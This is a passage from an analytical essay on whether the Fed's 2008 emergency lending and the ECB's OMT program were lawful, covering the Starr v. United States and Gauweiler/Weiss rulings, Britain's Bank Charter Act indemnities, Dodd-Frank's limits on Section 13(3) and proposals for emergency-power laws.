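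All of this research concerns quantitative easing, so it bears only indirectly on the Fed's emergency loans and on OMT. For OMT, anyone with a record of bond prices can check the fall in yields, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who worked at American universities, got almost the same figure as the ECB's economists. Their funding came from an institute at Goldman Sachs, which has its own interests in bond markets. The estimates of growth are much harder to check from outside because they depend on how long the researcher assumes the lower yields would last, and an employer's hopes can influence that assumption more easily than a recorded price.

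## What the courts decided afterwards

Judges ruled on the AIG rescue and on OMT within a day of each other in June 2015. AIG had long since repaid its loan, and the ECB had still not bought a bond under OMT. The American judge found that the government had broken the law but ordered it to pay nothing. The European judges found that the ECB had acted lawfully and counted the success of its OMT announcement in its favor.

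### A violation without damages

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the US government in 2011 for taking a 79.9 percent stake in AIG as a condition of the Fed's loan. Maurice Greenberg, AIG's chief executive until 2005, controlled Starr. About 275,000 shareholders joined the case, and Starr claimed more than $40 billion. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner testified at the 37-day trial in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

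Starr made two alternative claims under the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property. If the law allowed the Fed to demand the shares, Starr argued, the government had taken property for public use and owed the shareholders fair compensation. If the law did not allow it, the government had committed an "illegal exaction", meaning that officials had demanded property without legal authority. The two claims were incompatible, so the court had to decide what Section 13(3) permitted.

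In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, the trial judge, Wheeler (2015), held that Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act did not permit the Fed to take shares in AIG in return for a loan. Interest was the only charge for a loan specified in the statute. The Fed's "incidental powers" let it carry out what Congress had authorized but could not add a separate power, and in 75 years the Fed had never asked another Section 13(3) borrower for shares. Wheeler did not think the crisis changed this, and quoted a 1934 Supreme Court decision: "Emergency does not create power." AIG's board had voted to accept the terms, but Wheeler thought a company's consent could not make an unauthorized demand lawful.

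Wheeler had unusually good evidence of what officials believed, because he ordered the government to hand over its lawyers' correspondence. The day after the rescue, a lawyer at Davis Polk, the firm advising the New York Fed, wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", then asked who would challenge it. In October 2008 Thomas Baxter of the New York Fed told Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, "we agree that there is no power" for the Fed to hold AIG's shares. Ten years later, both men helped write the lawyers' defense of the stake.

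Their positions are less contradictory than they look, because the shares went into a trust for the Treasury's benefit and the Fed could say it never held them. Wheeler dismissed the trust as a formality. The New York Fed, in consultation with the Treasury, could appoint and remove the trustees, who had to act in the Treasury's interest. The trust also did not exist until January 2009, four months after the government took control of AIG.

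Wheeler ruled against the shareholders on damages, however. He put the government's profit from the shares at $22.7 billion, and the appeals court later put it at $17.6 billion or more, but precedent required him to measure what the owners had lost rather than what the government had gained. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have received nothing. Instead, the company survived and they kept a fifth of it. Their roughly 3 billion shares were worth nearly $10 billion at the closing price on the first trading day after the full terms became public.

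Wheeler therefore awarded nothing, "with some reluctance". He warned that the government could now impose almost any terms on a company it saved from bankruptcy, knowing that it would never have to pay. The Fed's demand was still unlawful, but the good result removed the penalty, because a loss becomes harder to prove the more completely a rescue succeeds.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, criticized both halves of the ruling. If "incidental powers" cover only what the statute expressly grants, the phrase adds nothing. Other courts had read the same words in banking law to include whatever is "convenient or useful" in exercising an express power. The Fed may also reasonably have wanted voting control to make sure AIG repaid the loan. This is a good argument for controlling AIG during the loan, but a weaker one for keeping the shares afterwards.

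On damages, the comment cited a Supreme Court decision issued a week after Wheeler's. The government had required raisin handlers to set aside part of their crop, which raised the price of the rest. The justices held that the government normally owed the market value of what it took, and they refused to subtract the benefit of higher prices. If that rule applied to AIG, the shareholders might have recovered billions.

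### Why the appeals court did not decide

Both sides appealed. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. All three judges agreed that Starr should lose, but Prost and Wallach gave different reasons.

Prost, writing for the majority, held that Starr lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. AIG had issued new shares to the government, which made each old share a smaller part of the company, but the government had not seized anyone's existing shares. If AIG had started with 100 shares, an investor with 10 of them would have owned 10 percent. After the government received its 79.9 percent, there would have been about 498 shares, and the same investor would have owned 2 percent.

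Every shareholder's stake shrank by the same proportion, so the complaint was in effect that AIG had sold new shares too cheaply. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, that claim belongs to the company, which would also receive any money recovered. Delaware makes an exception when a controlling shareholder makes a company issue it shares on unfair terms. Starr argued that the government had such control, since AIG had to accept its terms or go bankrupt. Prost answered that a lender with a strong bargaining position is still an outsider and owes the shareholders no duty of loyalty.

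Only AIG could have pursued the claim, and its board declined. The rule makes sense in ordinary business, where shareholders could otherwise sue over any contract they disliked, but it works badly in a government rescue. It leaves the decision to sue with the directors of a company that owes its survival to the government, and if they refuse, a court may never examine how officials used a public power.

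Wallach would have decided the question in the Fed's favor. Section 13(3) required loans to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank, and he reasoned that shares are a common form of security. But a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, and the government sold AIG's shares for its own profit. Wallach was more persuasive in pointing out that some of the legal memoranda Wheeler had treated as Alvarez's opinion were drafts by subordinates, and that Alvarez had struck out the relevant passages.

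Starr then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its petition concerned the standing rule, not the meaning of Section 13(3), according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. The Trump administration urged the justices not to hear the appeal, and in March 2018 they declined to do so (Chung 2018, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Greenberg Appeal Over AIG Bailout*). Their refusal set no precedent, Wheeler's finding no longer had legal force, Prost had declined to decide the issue, and Wallach's opinion bound nobody. Nearly ten years after the loan, the courts had given no binding answer on whether the Fed had been allowed to take the shares.

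The Fed's purchases of commercial paper had a weaker legal basis than the AIG loan but were even less likely to reach a judge. A court will consider whether a rescue was legal only if the person suing has lost something because of it. The companies that sold the paper had got the help they wanted, and American courts generally turn away people who sue only as taxpayers.

### Germany's objections to OMT

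German voters were able to challenge OMT in the German Constitutional Court. More than 11,000 people backed one of the complaints, and the Left Party's members of the Bundestag also brought a case. The individual complaints rested on the right to vote. If an EU institution assumes powers that Germany never gave it, German voters lose influence over how those powers are used. The court can therefore require the government and the Bundestag to oppose an EU act that exceeds the institution's powers (an ultra vires act), but only if the breach is obvious and significantly shifts power away from the member states.

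The Federal Constitutional Court's *Principal proceedings ESM/ECB* (2014) gives the judges' preliminary view, by six votes to two, that OMT probably exceeded the ECB's powers. They saw the program's immediate aim as narrowing the gaps between governments' borrowing costs, which they considered economic policy and therefore a matter for the member states. The ECB would buy only certain countries' bonds, alongside the rescue funds and with much the same effect, but without the parliamentary approval those funds needed.

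The judges also doubted the ECB's argument about monetary transmission. If every disruption justified buying bonds, the ECB could respond to any fall in a state's credit rating by buying that state's debt, and little would remain of the ban on monetary financing. This objection is hard to answer, because a government's financial trouble nearly always disrupts lending in its own country.

The judges did not block OMT but referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the first time they had done so, and suggested changes that might make the program acceptable. The ECB would have to refuse to share losses if a state restructured its debt, limit its purchases, and avoid interfering with market prices where possible. Without unlimited purchases and equal ranking with other creditors, OMT might not have stopped the panic.

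*The German Constitutional Court's decision on OMT*, published by the economic research network CEPR, reports that risk premiums on the crisis countries' bonds kept falling throughout 2014, even though some commentators called the program "effectively dead". Investors may have expected the EU court to overrule the German court's objections, or they may no longer have needed the promise of bond purchases as much as in 2012.

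Both dissenting judges thought the court should have rejected the complaints. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff argued that the possible responses ranged from a statement of disapproval to leaving the euro, and that only politicians could choose among them. Michael Gerhardt noted that the Bundestag could have criticized OMT or threatened to sue, and read its inaction as the parliamentary majority's choice. Lübbe-Wolff's point is strong because judges have no good basis for choosing among those responses. Gerhardt's argument gives a lot of weight to inaction, though voters can hold members of parliament accountable for a recorded vote much more easily than for a decision not to hold one.

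### How the EU court approved OMT

Eight governments and the ECB asked the Court of Justice of the European Union not to hear some or all of the case, in several instances because the ECB had not put OMT into effect. The court heard it anyway, and *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), named after a German politician who had complained, established that judges could review the ECB's promise even though the bank had never acted on it.

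The treaties set out the goals and tools of monetary policy but do not define it. The court looked mainly at OMT's objectives, then at its methods. According to the ECB's press release, OMT aimed to repair monetary transmission and keep monetary policy uniform across the euro area. Both aims served price stability, and the ECB's statute allowed it to buy bonds in the market. The court treated any help for the euro area's stability as an indirect effect that did not make OMT economic policy.

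By this reasoning, buying a Spanish bond is economic policy if the rescue fund does it and monetary policy if the ECB does. Purpose can legitimately distinguish otherwise identical acts, as it does elsewhere in law. But the court took the ECB's purpose largely from the ECB's own announcement, whereas the German judges had wanted to determine it objectively. An institution that can define its own purpose can considerably influence the limits of its powers.

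The court then tested proportionality. In EU law, a measure must be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aims. The judges applied each part of the test lightly:

- **Suitability.** The ECB had concluded that part of the extra interest states paid came from unjustified fear of a breakup. The court asked only whether this contained a "manifest error of assessment" and found none.
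- **Necessity.** The court was satisfied with the restrictions already built into OMT. It did not require a cap, which it thought would make the program less effective.
- **Balance.** In a single sentence, the court stated that the ECB had weighed the interests involved so as to prevent clearly disproportionate harm. It did not examine how the ECB had done so.

In return for this broad discretion, the ECB had to examine the evidence carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. The court accepted a press release and some draft legal texts as enough.

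The court also noted that nobody in the case had disputed the ECB's claim that the announcement alone had worked, and that the bank had not needed to use OMT in more than two years. The Governing Council could not have known either fact when it approved the program in September 2012. If the ECB had bought €300 billion of bonds and lost money on them, the legal question would have been the same, but the judges would have found it harder to describe the program as limited.

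The court set some limits. It held that the ECB could not buy bonds from investors if this had the same effect as buying them from governments. The ECB told the judges that, to keep banks from acting as go-betweens, it would wait for a minimum period after each bond issue and would not announce its purchases in advance. A bank holding €1 billion of new bonds would then bear the risk itself, and would lose €20 million if their price fell 2 percent while it waited. But the judges rejected the German court's request that the ECB avoid sharing losses, because anyone who buys bonds in the market runs that risk.

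In June 2016 the German court accepted OMT on condition that the ECB kept to these limits (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme*, 2016). IMFS's *More distance of the Federal Constitutional Court to the ECJ's reasoning* (2016), a statement by the economist Volker Wieland, lists several of the conditions under which the Bundesbank could take part. The ECB could not announce purchases, had to wait after each bond was issued before buying it, and could buy only the bonds of states that were able to borrow in the market. It could hold bonds to maturity only in exceptional cases. The German judges also required the volume of purchases to be limited from the outset, going further than the EU court, which had explicitly refused to demand a cap.

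### The Weiss judgment

The German court finally objected to a different program. In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds across the euro area under its Public Sector Purchase Programme to raise inflation, which was too low. It used this program heavily, unlike OMT, and had accumulated more than €2 trillion of bonds by late 2019. In December 2018 the EU court approved the program in *Weiss*, again applying a light test of proportionality.

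On May 5, 2020, the German judges voted seven to one not to follow that ruling. They argued that a proportionality test means little unless someone weighs a policy's side effects against its benefits. Low interest rates reduced savers' returns, raised property prices and kept failing companies alive, and the ECB had not shown that it had considered these effects. The judges called the EU court's reasoning incomprehensible and therefore not binding in Germany. Unless the ECB showed within three months that the program was proportionate, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

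The German judges had a strong case on substance. In *Gauweiler*, the EU court addressed balance in a single sentence, which shows how little its test could require. The German judges' remedy was much harder to defend, because if each member state's highest court could set aside EU rulings it found unconvincing, the ECB would have to follow different laws in different countries.

Officials settled the conflict without either side conceding. The ECB did not answer the German Constitutional Court directly because it considered itself subject only to the EU court. In June 2020 its Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and the Bundestag. In July the Bundestag voted that the ECB had adequately explained itself. The Bundesbank continued buying throughout.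 In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected requests to enforce its judgment more strictly.

The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany in June 2021 for breaching the primacy of EU law. It closed them in December, after the German government affirmed that primacy and promised to do everything in its power to prevent another breach. It is unclear how the government could keep that promise, since it cannot tell independent judges how to rule. The dispute did bring one democratic gain, because the Bundestag, which had never voted on OMT, voted on the ECB's purchases after a court had made them impossible to ignore.

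### What judges could do, and whether they deferred

The Court of Federal Claims could award money but could not have stopped the AIG loan. It awarded no damages, so its ruling only embarrassed the government. The EU court could have declared OMT invalid for the whole euro area. The German court could not cancel an ECB decision, but it could bar the Bundesbank, which made about a quarter of the purchases in the *Weiss* case, from taking part. A milder remedy, the demand for reasons in *Weiss*, was the one that changed officials' behavior. They produced an explanation within weeks, although the ECB did not alter the program.

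One reading is that courts defer to central banks when the stakes are highest. Wheeler ruled against the Fed, but his ruling cost taxpayers nothing. The EU court applied a lenient test to a promise whose removal might have revived the crisis, and the German court twice threatened to exclude the Bundesbank but never did.

But much of this deference was routine. Prost applied the usual rules on who may sue when a company issues new shares. The EU court reviewed the ECB's technical judgments lightly, citing earlier cases on fuel additives and carbon emissions that did not involve a currency crisis. *Weiss* also counts against the theory, since the German judges issued their harshest ruling during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Even then, they gave the ECB three months to respond and said the ruling did not cover its new pandemic purchases. The cases better support the narrower claim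 that judges were willing to declare limits during and after a crisis, but avoided orders that would have disrupted markets immediately.

Defenders of judicial review reply that it constrains officials mainly before anyone sues, because they design programs to survive in court. The AIG rescue weakens that argument. Officials knew that the law might not let the Fed own shares, so Baxter devised the trust, which changed the legal owner but left the government in control. The Davis Polk lawyer who asked who would challenge the government evidently expected little constraint from the courts.

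The evidence from the ECB is better. OMT's restriction to short-term bonds and its reliance on rescue programs helped it survive review by the EU court, although opposition inside the Governing Council may have shaped those limits as much as fear of judges did. The program challenged in *Weiss* is a clearer example. The ECB announced it in January 2015, eight days after an adviser to the EU court recommended approving OMT with safeguards. It included a waiting period after each bond issue, a fixed formula for dividing purchases among countries and a cap on the ECB's share of each state's bonds. In 2020 the German judges relied on such limits when they declined to find that the program was monetary financing. By then the ECB had decided not to apply the cap to its pandemic purchases.

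## How legislatures and auditors responded afterwards

A legislature can approve an unlawful act on the ground that the public needed it. Judges could rule that officials had exceeded their powers, but they could not give this kind of approval. The British Parliament gave it in the nineteenth century, and its procedure offers a standard for judging what happened after 2008 and 2012.

### Permission to break the Bank Charter Act

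Parliament passed the Bank Charter Act of 1844 to prevent crises caused by too much paper money. Under the Act, the Bank of England could issue only £14 million of notes backed by securities (£14.475 million by 1857) and needed gold to match every note beyond that. Huang and Thomas point out in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, that the limit also made it hard for the Bank to act as a lender of last resort, since everyone wants notes at once in a panic.

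In each of the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, ministers wrote to the Bank that it could exceed the limit. They promised that, if it did, they would ask Parliament for an indemnity, a law that protects people from the consequences of having broken another law. In 1847 the letter calmed the panic so quickly that the Bank stayed within the limit and no indemnity was necessary. Ministers still summoned Parliament early to "sanction or censure their proceedings", as a speaker in the Lords later put it in a debate recorded in Hansard. In February 1848 the House of Commons resolved, without a recorded vote, that the ministers had been justified.

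The Bank did break the law in 1857. On November 11 its lending department had £957,000 of notes left, against £12.9 million of private deposits. The government sent its letter the next day, and the Bank transferred £2 million of extra notes to the lending department. At most £928,000 of this reached the public. On December 4 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Cornewall Lewis, gave the Commons the daily figures. According to Hansard, he said that the Bank's directors had been ready to obey the law and had not asked for the letter, so the decision was the government's. He told members to indemnify the directors if they thought the decision right, and to "refuse that indemnity" if they thought it wrong. Hansard also records one member's objection that the House was acting on "very slender evidence" and that ministers had asked the Bank to commit a misdemeanor. Parliament passed the indemnity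 bill.

In 1866 William Gladstone, then Chancellor, told the Commons about the letter on the evening ministers decided to send it. Hansard records that the Bank's reserves had fallen that day from nearly £6 million to little more than £3 million. The Spectator reported a few days later that the reserve of notes was down to £730,830 but that the Bank had not broken the law.

Elected ministers gave the permission and answered for it in Parliament, which makes these cases very different from 2008 and 2012. But Parliament voted on the indemnity after it knew that the letter had worked, and Lewis used the favorable result as an argument. Refusing the indemnity would have exposed the directors to punishment for helping to stop a panic, so a vote of this kind can easily turn into a judgment on results.

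Repetition also weakened the rule. Lewis cited 1847 as a precedent, and Huang and Thomas suggest that by 1878 and 1890 the mere expectation of another letter helped keep markets calm. Robert Peel, the prime minister behind the 1844 act, had told the Bank's governor that if a crisis required someone to take a grave responsibility, "I dare say men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility." Ministers required the Bank not to profit from the suspension in the long run, but Huang and Thomas found no evidence that it ever handed over the profits, and its dividends typically rose after each crisis.

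### Breaking the rule openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed a similar general theory, the Extra-Legal Measures model. Under this model, officials facing a grave threat may break the law if they believe this is necessary to protect the public, but they must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act or punish it. Gross argues that this can protect the rule of law better than a strained legal reading that later officials could reuse, because an admitted breach leaves the rule unchanged. Officials also have a reason to hesitate, because they cannot be sure the public will forgive them.

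| Step | Britain, 1857 | Fed, 2008 | ECB, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took responsibility | Elected ministers | The Fed, with the Treasury's support | The ECB's Governing Council |
| Did they admit breaking the law? | Yes | No | No |
| What did they disclose? | Daily figures, within weeks | Terms of programs at once, most borrowers' names in 2010 | Terms of the offer, with no purchases to report |
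| Did a legislature vote on the act? | Yes, it passed an indemnity | Not on the loans themselves | No |

Most importantly, the Fed and the ECB maintained that they had acted lawfully, so they had nothing to ask legislators to forgive. It was also harder to tell who was responsible in 2008 than in 1857. Treasury Secretary Paulson publicly described the Bear Stearns rescue as the Fed's decision, according to Kathryn Judge, a Columbia law professor, in *Guarantor of Last Resort*. But he had been involved throughout, and he wrote to Geithner that he supported the rescue and that any loss might reduce what the Fed paid the Treasury.

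The Bush administration asked Congress for the $700 billion rescue fund. In a 2009 comparison with the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, Posner and Vermeule attribute this to political weakness. After the attacks, the administration had claimed constitutional power to defy statutes, but by 2008 it had lost too much popularity and credibility to try that again. If they are right, officials are most likely to seek permission from legislatures when they lack the political strength to act alone.

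Officials who sincerely believed their actions were lawful can reasonably answer that they owed nobody a confession. In 2012 an admission might also have undermined the rescue, because investors would hardly have trusted Draghi's promise to buy bonds without limit if he had said that it broke the treaties and depended on later forgiveness. The British letters had less of this problem because they came from a government that could normally count on the Commons' support. Gross's model therefore suits a single act, such as an emergency loan, better than a rescue that works only if people believe it will continue.

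### What Congress made the Fed reveal

In the 2008 rescue act, Congress required reports on the Fed's new emergency loans. In 2009 it let its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examine the Fed's help to single companies, but not its broad lending programs. These audits could cover the Maiden Lane vehicles and two guarantees that the Fed had joined after the rescue act passed, one for more than $300 billion of Citigroup's assets and the other for $118 billion of Bank of America's. Officials never completed the Bank of America guarantee.

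The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, ordered the Fed to publish the names of its crisis borrowers and the terms of their loans by December 1 of that year. For later Section 13(3) programs, the Fed has to release the same details within a year of closing the program. The delay is a compromise. If the Fed names a borrower during a panic, other lenders may take the loan as a sign of trouble and withdraw their money, so firms might refuse help until it is too late. But legislators who learn the names two years later can only criticize decisions they can no longer influence.

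The act also ordered a GAO audit of every emergency program the Fed had created since December 2007. As the Congressional Research Service explains, auditors could examine accounting, internal controls, collateral policies, favoritism and the use of outside contractors, but Congress did not let them conduct an economic evaluation. They therefore could not judge whether a loan to a bank had been good for the country, only whether the Fed had followed its own rules in making it.

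The GAO reported in July 2011 that it had found no sign of major accounting failures. Its seven recommendations concerned how the Fed had managed the programs. The Reserve Banks had awarded most of their large contracts without competition, and the auditors wanted stronger policies on conflicts of interest and clearer rules on when to restrict a risky borrower's access. They also reported that 59 percent of the credit from the commercial paper program went to American subsidiaries of foreign firms. This broke no rule, and a panic in New York can easily start with a foreign bank's subsidiary, but members of Congress would probably have wanted a discussion in 2008 about whom to help.

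### How Dodd-Frank rewrote Section 13(3)

Congress wanted to stop the Fed from rescuing individual firms while leaving it able to lend to a whole market in a panic. It told the Fed to write detailed rules, which the Fed completed in December 2015, more than five years later. The Congressional Research Service sets out the changes:

| | Before 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | The Fed's 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
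| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Participants in a program with "broad-based eligibility" | At least five firms must be eligible |
| Purpose | Not specified | Liquidity for the financial system, not aid to a failing company | No program to help firms avoid bankruptcy, and no loan to one firm to save another |
| Insolvent borrowers | Not excluded | Excluded if in bankruptcy or similar proceedings | Also excluded if behind on debts in the past 90 days |
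| Security | Whatever satisfied the Reserve Bank | Enough to protect taxpayers from losses | The Fed must assign the collateral a value when it lends |
| Removing a firm's bad assets | Not addressed | No program designed to do this for a single company | The ban also covers groups of failing firms |
| Approval | The Fed's Board | The Board and the Treasury secretary | No program without the secretary's approval |
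| Duration | No fixed limit | Must end in a "timely and orderly fashion" | One year, unless five governors and the secretary extend it |
| Interest rate | Same standard as ordinary loans to banks | Largely unchanged | Above the market rate of normal times |

Several of these rules would each have prohibited the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues. Bernanke accepted the restrictions, writing in 2015 that the Fed no longer needed the power to lend to a single troubled company because Dodd-Frank had created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, a procedure for winding up a large financial firm without an ordinary bankruptcy.

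Congress treated the commercial paper program differently. By 2010 it knew that the Fed had bought unsecured debt through a special purpose vehicle. It barred the Fed from using such vehicles to remove one firm's bad assets but otherwise let it keep using them. The Fed's defenders can fairly call this approval of the method, and it is probably the closest Congress came to ratifying the 2008 lending. But leaving a practice alone in a long reform bill is much weaker consent than the indemnity of 1857, which members could not pass without knowing exactly what they were excusing.

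The Treasury secretary's veto gave emergency lending more input legitimacy, because the secretary answers to an elected president. It also let the administration block a rescue or bargain over its terms. Judge thinks the change was smaller than it looks, since inside accounts suggest the Fed would not have supported Bear Stearns or AIG without the secretary's approval. Even so, requiring the secretary's formal signature makes it harder to back a rescue in private and attribute it to the Fed in public.

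Critics doubted that the new wording would restrain the Fed. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, said Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed to rein in" the Fed's emergency lending. The House twice passed bills to restrict it further, the first in November 2015, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, warned that such limits would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis".

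### The amended clause in 2020 and 2023

In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted financial markets, the Fed opened six lending programs under Section 13(3). Four closely copied programs from 2008. The other two would buy the bonds of large companies, which the Fed had not done in the earlier crisis. The Treasury secretary approved all six and pledged $10 billion to absorb losses on each, except the program for securities dealers. If a program bought $100 billion of debt, that money would cover losses of up to 10 percent. The 2008 commercial paper program had no comparable backing. The public would still bear any losses, but the Treasury would absorb them before the Fed did.

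Congress then voted on this kind of lending before most of it took place, which it had not done in 2008. The CARES Act, which the Senate passed 96 to 0 on March 25 and the president signed two days later, provided at least $454 billion to support the Fed's programs. Legislators knew they were putting public money at risk and roughly how the Fed would use it, but they left the choice of borrowers and terms to the Fed and the Treasury.

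It is less clear that members of Congress knew which limits they were lifting. The bill stated that the applicable requirements of Section 13(3) would still apply. But *The Federal Reserve and the 2020 Economic and Financial Crisis*, a legal analysis of the response, concludes that the act implicitly suspended several restrictions on Fed lending. It also finds that ten of the Fed's sixteen programs that year went beyond the central bank's traditional role by directly supporting financial markets and the wider economy. Verret (2021), in *Sue the Fed*, argues that some of the lending violated the limits Congress had adopted in 2010. The open vote gave the programs a stronger claim to congressional consent than anything in 2008, but that consent can hardly cover any changes members did not notice.

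The elected branches also decided when the programs would end. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of them beyond the end of the year and asked the Fed to return the unused money. The Fed said publicly that it would rather have kept them, but complied. In December Congress took back most of the money and barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to finance copies of most of these programs. Under the law as it stood in 2008, the Fed could have kept lending without the secretary's agreement.

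In March 2023, depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest American bank, and on Signature Bank. The law insured deposits only up to $250,000, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Treasury guaranteed all deposits at both banks, using an exception for threats to the whole financial system. *Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026), a law student's essay in the *Virginia Law Review Online*, notes that the statute requires a danger of "serious adverse effects" but does not define how serious they must be.

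The Fed used Section 13(3) for a separate measure, the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year. The Fed accepted government-backed bonds as collateral at face value, although rising interest rates had reduced their market price. A bank with bonds that would repay $100 million at maturity but sell for $85 million could therefore borrow $100 million. Dodd-Frank required enough collateral to protect taxpayers, and $15 million of this loan had none at market prices.

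The Fed could reasonably answer that the bonds would repay in full if held to maturity, that it could pursue the bank for any shortfall, and that the Treasury had pledged $25 billion against losses. The program was also open to banks generally and had the Treasury secretary's approval. But a bank that failed within the year might be unable to cover the shortfall, so the Fed was again relying on its own view of what the collateral was worth. Congress had tightened the wording of the security requirement, but the Fed still decided whether a loan met it.

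### What the European Parliament can do

Congress rewrote the Fed's emergency power by majority vote less than two years after the AIG loan. No European legislature could have done the same to the ECB, because its price stability goal and the ban on monetary financing can change only by treaty amendment. The European Parliament and the member governments can amend some articles of the ECB's statute by ordinary legislation, including the one on buying assets in the market, but only if the European Commission proposes the change or the ECB recommends it. They did not use this procedure to define or limit OMT.

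The European Parliament oversees the ECB mainly by asking questions. The ECB must send it an annual report, which the ECB's president presents and members may debate. The president also appears before the Parliament's economic affairs committee about four times a year. Members can pass a critical resolution, but they cannot dismiss the president, cut the ECB's budget or reverse a decision. When governments choose a new president, they must consult the Parliament but may ignore its opinion. The ECB's statute limits the EU's auditors to examining how efficiently the bank is managed.

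This arrangement provides some throughput legitimacy. Draghi had to defend OMT in public, and in October 2012 he went to Berlin to answer questions from members of the Bundestag, although no law required it. But accountability after the fact normally includes the possibility of a sanction, and legislators could not impose one. They also could not change OMT's legal position by ratifying it.

After the crisis, governments gave the ECB more power by making it the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks. The European Parliament used the negotiations to gain a veto over who chairs the ECB's supervisory board. Parliament could win this concession because supervision was a new task for the ECB, but it had no comparable leverage over monetary policy, which the treaties had already assigned to the ECB.

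### How to write an emergency law

In *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?*, Eric Posner argues that the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury acted without legal authority many times, and that Dodd-Frank made the problem worse by weakening them. He would give the agencies more power, including by letting the Fed put capital into failing firms. This would make future rescues lawful, but it would let unelected officials make the kind of spending decision that Congress made in October 2008. Testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes nearly the opposite view, that officials should have followed the rule of law in 2008 instead of improvising.

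Kathryn Judge looks for a way between these positions. In *Guarantor of Last Resort*, she argues that secured loans cannot stop a run when people have good reason to doubt a bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has assets worth only $90 million. If the central bank lends it $30 million against good collateral, the first depositors to leave get all their money back. The remaining depositors are owed $70 million, with only $60 million of assets left to pay them. They now have a reason to run, because their deposits are backed by about 86 cents on the dollar, down from 90 cents before the loan. A government guarantee removes that reason, because every depositor will be paid in full even if the bank's assets fall short.

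Judge would therefore create an Emergency Guarantee Authority. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, could guarantee almost any kind of debt that threatened the financial system. All guarantees would end two years after the secretary first used the power, and the secretary could not protect the same class of creditors again unless Congress agreed. Within a year, the secretary would have to tell Congress what had gone wrong and what should happen next. Postponing Congress's decision is meant to give legislators time to learn about the problem. In 2008 they had two weeks, and *Guarantor of Last Resort* calls it "laughable" to think that Congress meaningfully shaped the response.

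The proposal would also have made it harder to avoid responsibility for the collapse of Lehman Brothers, since the secretary could not have blamed a lack of legal power. Its weakness is the deadline. Creditors who still doubted the banks after 23 months would have strong reason to withdraw their money before the guarantees ended. Congress might then have to choose between extending the guarantees and risking a new panic, a choice much like the one it faced in September 2008. In the example above, the guarantee would cost the public $10 million if the bank failed, and no legislator would have approved that particular loss.

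Other proposals keep the broad discretion but change who has to agree to its use, or who pays. Jeffrey Gordon, also at Columbia, and Christopher Muller proposed a $1 trillion standby fund, financed by charges on large financial firms. The Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC would all have to agree before anyone could use it. Brookings' *Democratically accountable adhocracy?* (2016) recommends an "accountable slush fund", which policymakers could use almost as they liked, provided they publicly declared an emergency and accepted a stricter review afterwards. This resembles Gross's model, except that Congress would have authorized the improvisation beforehand, so nobody would need to break the law.

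Menon thinks Congress should be more specific about emergency powers. He is responding to Samer Saffarini, who expects, in the same journal, that courts will discipline regulators now that the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Menon argues that courts are too slow for a panic, and that officials who fear losing a lawsuit may hesitate until it is too late. He proposes "legible emergency powers", which would set out in advance what counts as an emergency, what officials may do and what they must disclose. One of his models is the Stafford Act, the American disaster relief law, which lists hurricanes, earthquakes and other events that can count as a major disaster. Another is the Defense Production Act, under which the president must make four specific findings before controlling the distribution of a scarce material.

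Clear triggers would help courts and legislators judge whether officials had acted properly. But they are harder to write for financial panics than for hurricanes, which recur in a recognizable form, because panics tend to start in places regulators aren't watching. Judge cites the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, who found that eleven of the twelve most significant American financial crises began outside the regulated banking system. A list of triggers drawn up in 2006 might well have left out a run on repo lenders. The Stafford Act has a second, looser trigger, which lets the president declare an emergency to "avert the threat of a catastrophe", a phrase hardly more precise than "unusual and exigent circumstances". Menon concedes that his approach would reduce flexibility, but he thinks this is justified because officials would be confident that they were acting lawfully.

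Congress could set a time limit on emergency lending programs without predicting the next crisis, even if it left the conditions for starting them vague. Section 13(3) still sets no firm limit. It requires only that programs end in a timely way, and the one-year limit comes from the Fed's own rule. Five governors and the Treasury secretary can extend a program beyond a year without a vote in Congress.

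## What happened to public trust and independence

No legislature gave the Fed's 2008 loans or the ECB's OMT program the direct approval that Parliament gave the Bank of England in 1857. Their defenders can still look for approval among the public. If people accept unelected power because it solves their problems, successful rescues should have raised trust in both central banks, or at least stopped it from falling. Surveys can test this prediction, but they measure whether people accept a power, not whether they should.

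### Trust in the ECB

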